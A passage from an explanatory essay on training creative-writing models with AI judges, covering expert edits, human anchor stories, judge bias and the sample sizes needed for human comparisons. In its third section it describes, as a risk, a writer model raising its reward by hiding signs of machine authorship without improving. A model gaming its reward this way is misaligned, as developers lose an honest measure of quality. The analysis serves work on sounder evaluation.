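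### Expert edits and human anchors

Expert edits could target the style bonus more directly. When a professional writer edits a machine's paragraph, the two versions have the same subject and nearly the same events, and differ mostly in what the editor thought was wrong. *Can AI Writing Be Salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) proposed using edits to bring machine prose closer to human taste. A reward model trained on pairs of original and edited paragraphs should learn to give lower scores to prose with the clichés and needless explanations that editors remove. Edits to single paragraphs would teach it less about plot or character, and it would learn the preferences of those particular editors.

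Another remedy is to have the judge compare each draft with a fixed set of human stories, called anchors. Anchors can stop the standard from drifting as the writer changes, but they also bring back the judge's constant bias, which canceled out when it compared drafts only with one another.

Suppose the anchor in the invented example is a human story of quality 6.5. An unbiased judge would prefer only draft B to it, so only B would get the reward. A biased judge adds the style bonus and the constant of 2, so the drafts score 9, 9, 10 and 10. All of them beat the human story and get the same reward, so the writer model learns nothing from the comparison. An anchor therefore works only if the judge has no preference for machine text, or if developers have measured the preference against human readers' judgments and subtracted it.

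An anchor that is too good can also make the rewards identical. If the human story had a quality of 8, an unbiased judge would prefer it to all four drafts. Developers could avoid this by using several human stories of different quality for each prompt.

A reward model trained always to score human stories above machine ones may learn to detect machine text instead of judging quality. The writer could then raise its score by hiding the signs of machine authorship without writing any better. The training labels would also sometimes be wrong, since experts preferred the fine-tuned models' excerpts to the creative writing students' work more often than not. The labels would need to come from readers who choose the better text in each pair without knowing who wrote it.

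Those fine-tuned models also showed that a writer can learn from human writing without a judge, since they were trained to reproduce published passages. This method needs a large body of good writing to imitate, and, unlike a judge, it gives the writer no feedback on its own drafts.

Whichever judge developers use, they can check its effect by having people compare the writer's latest stories with earlier ones. They would need about 400 independent choices to detect a 57% preference four times out of five at the usual 5% significance level. Fein and colleagues collected about 400 choices for their 40 pairs of machine stories. Developers would need more if each reader compared several pairs or if many readers saw the same pairs, because those choices would not be independent.
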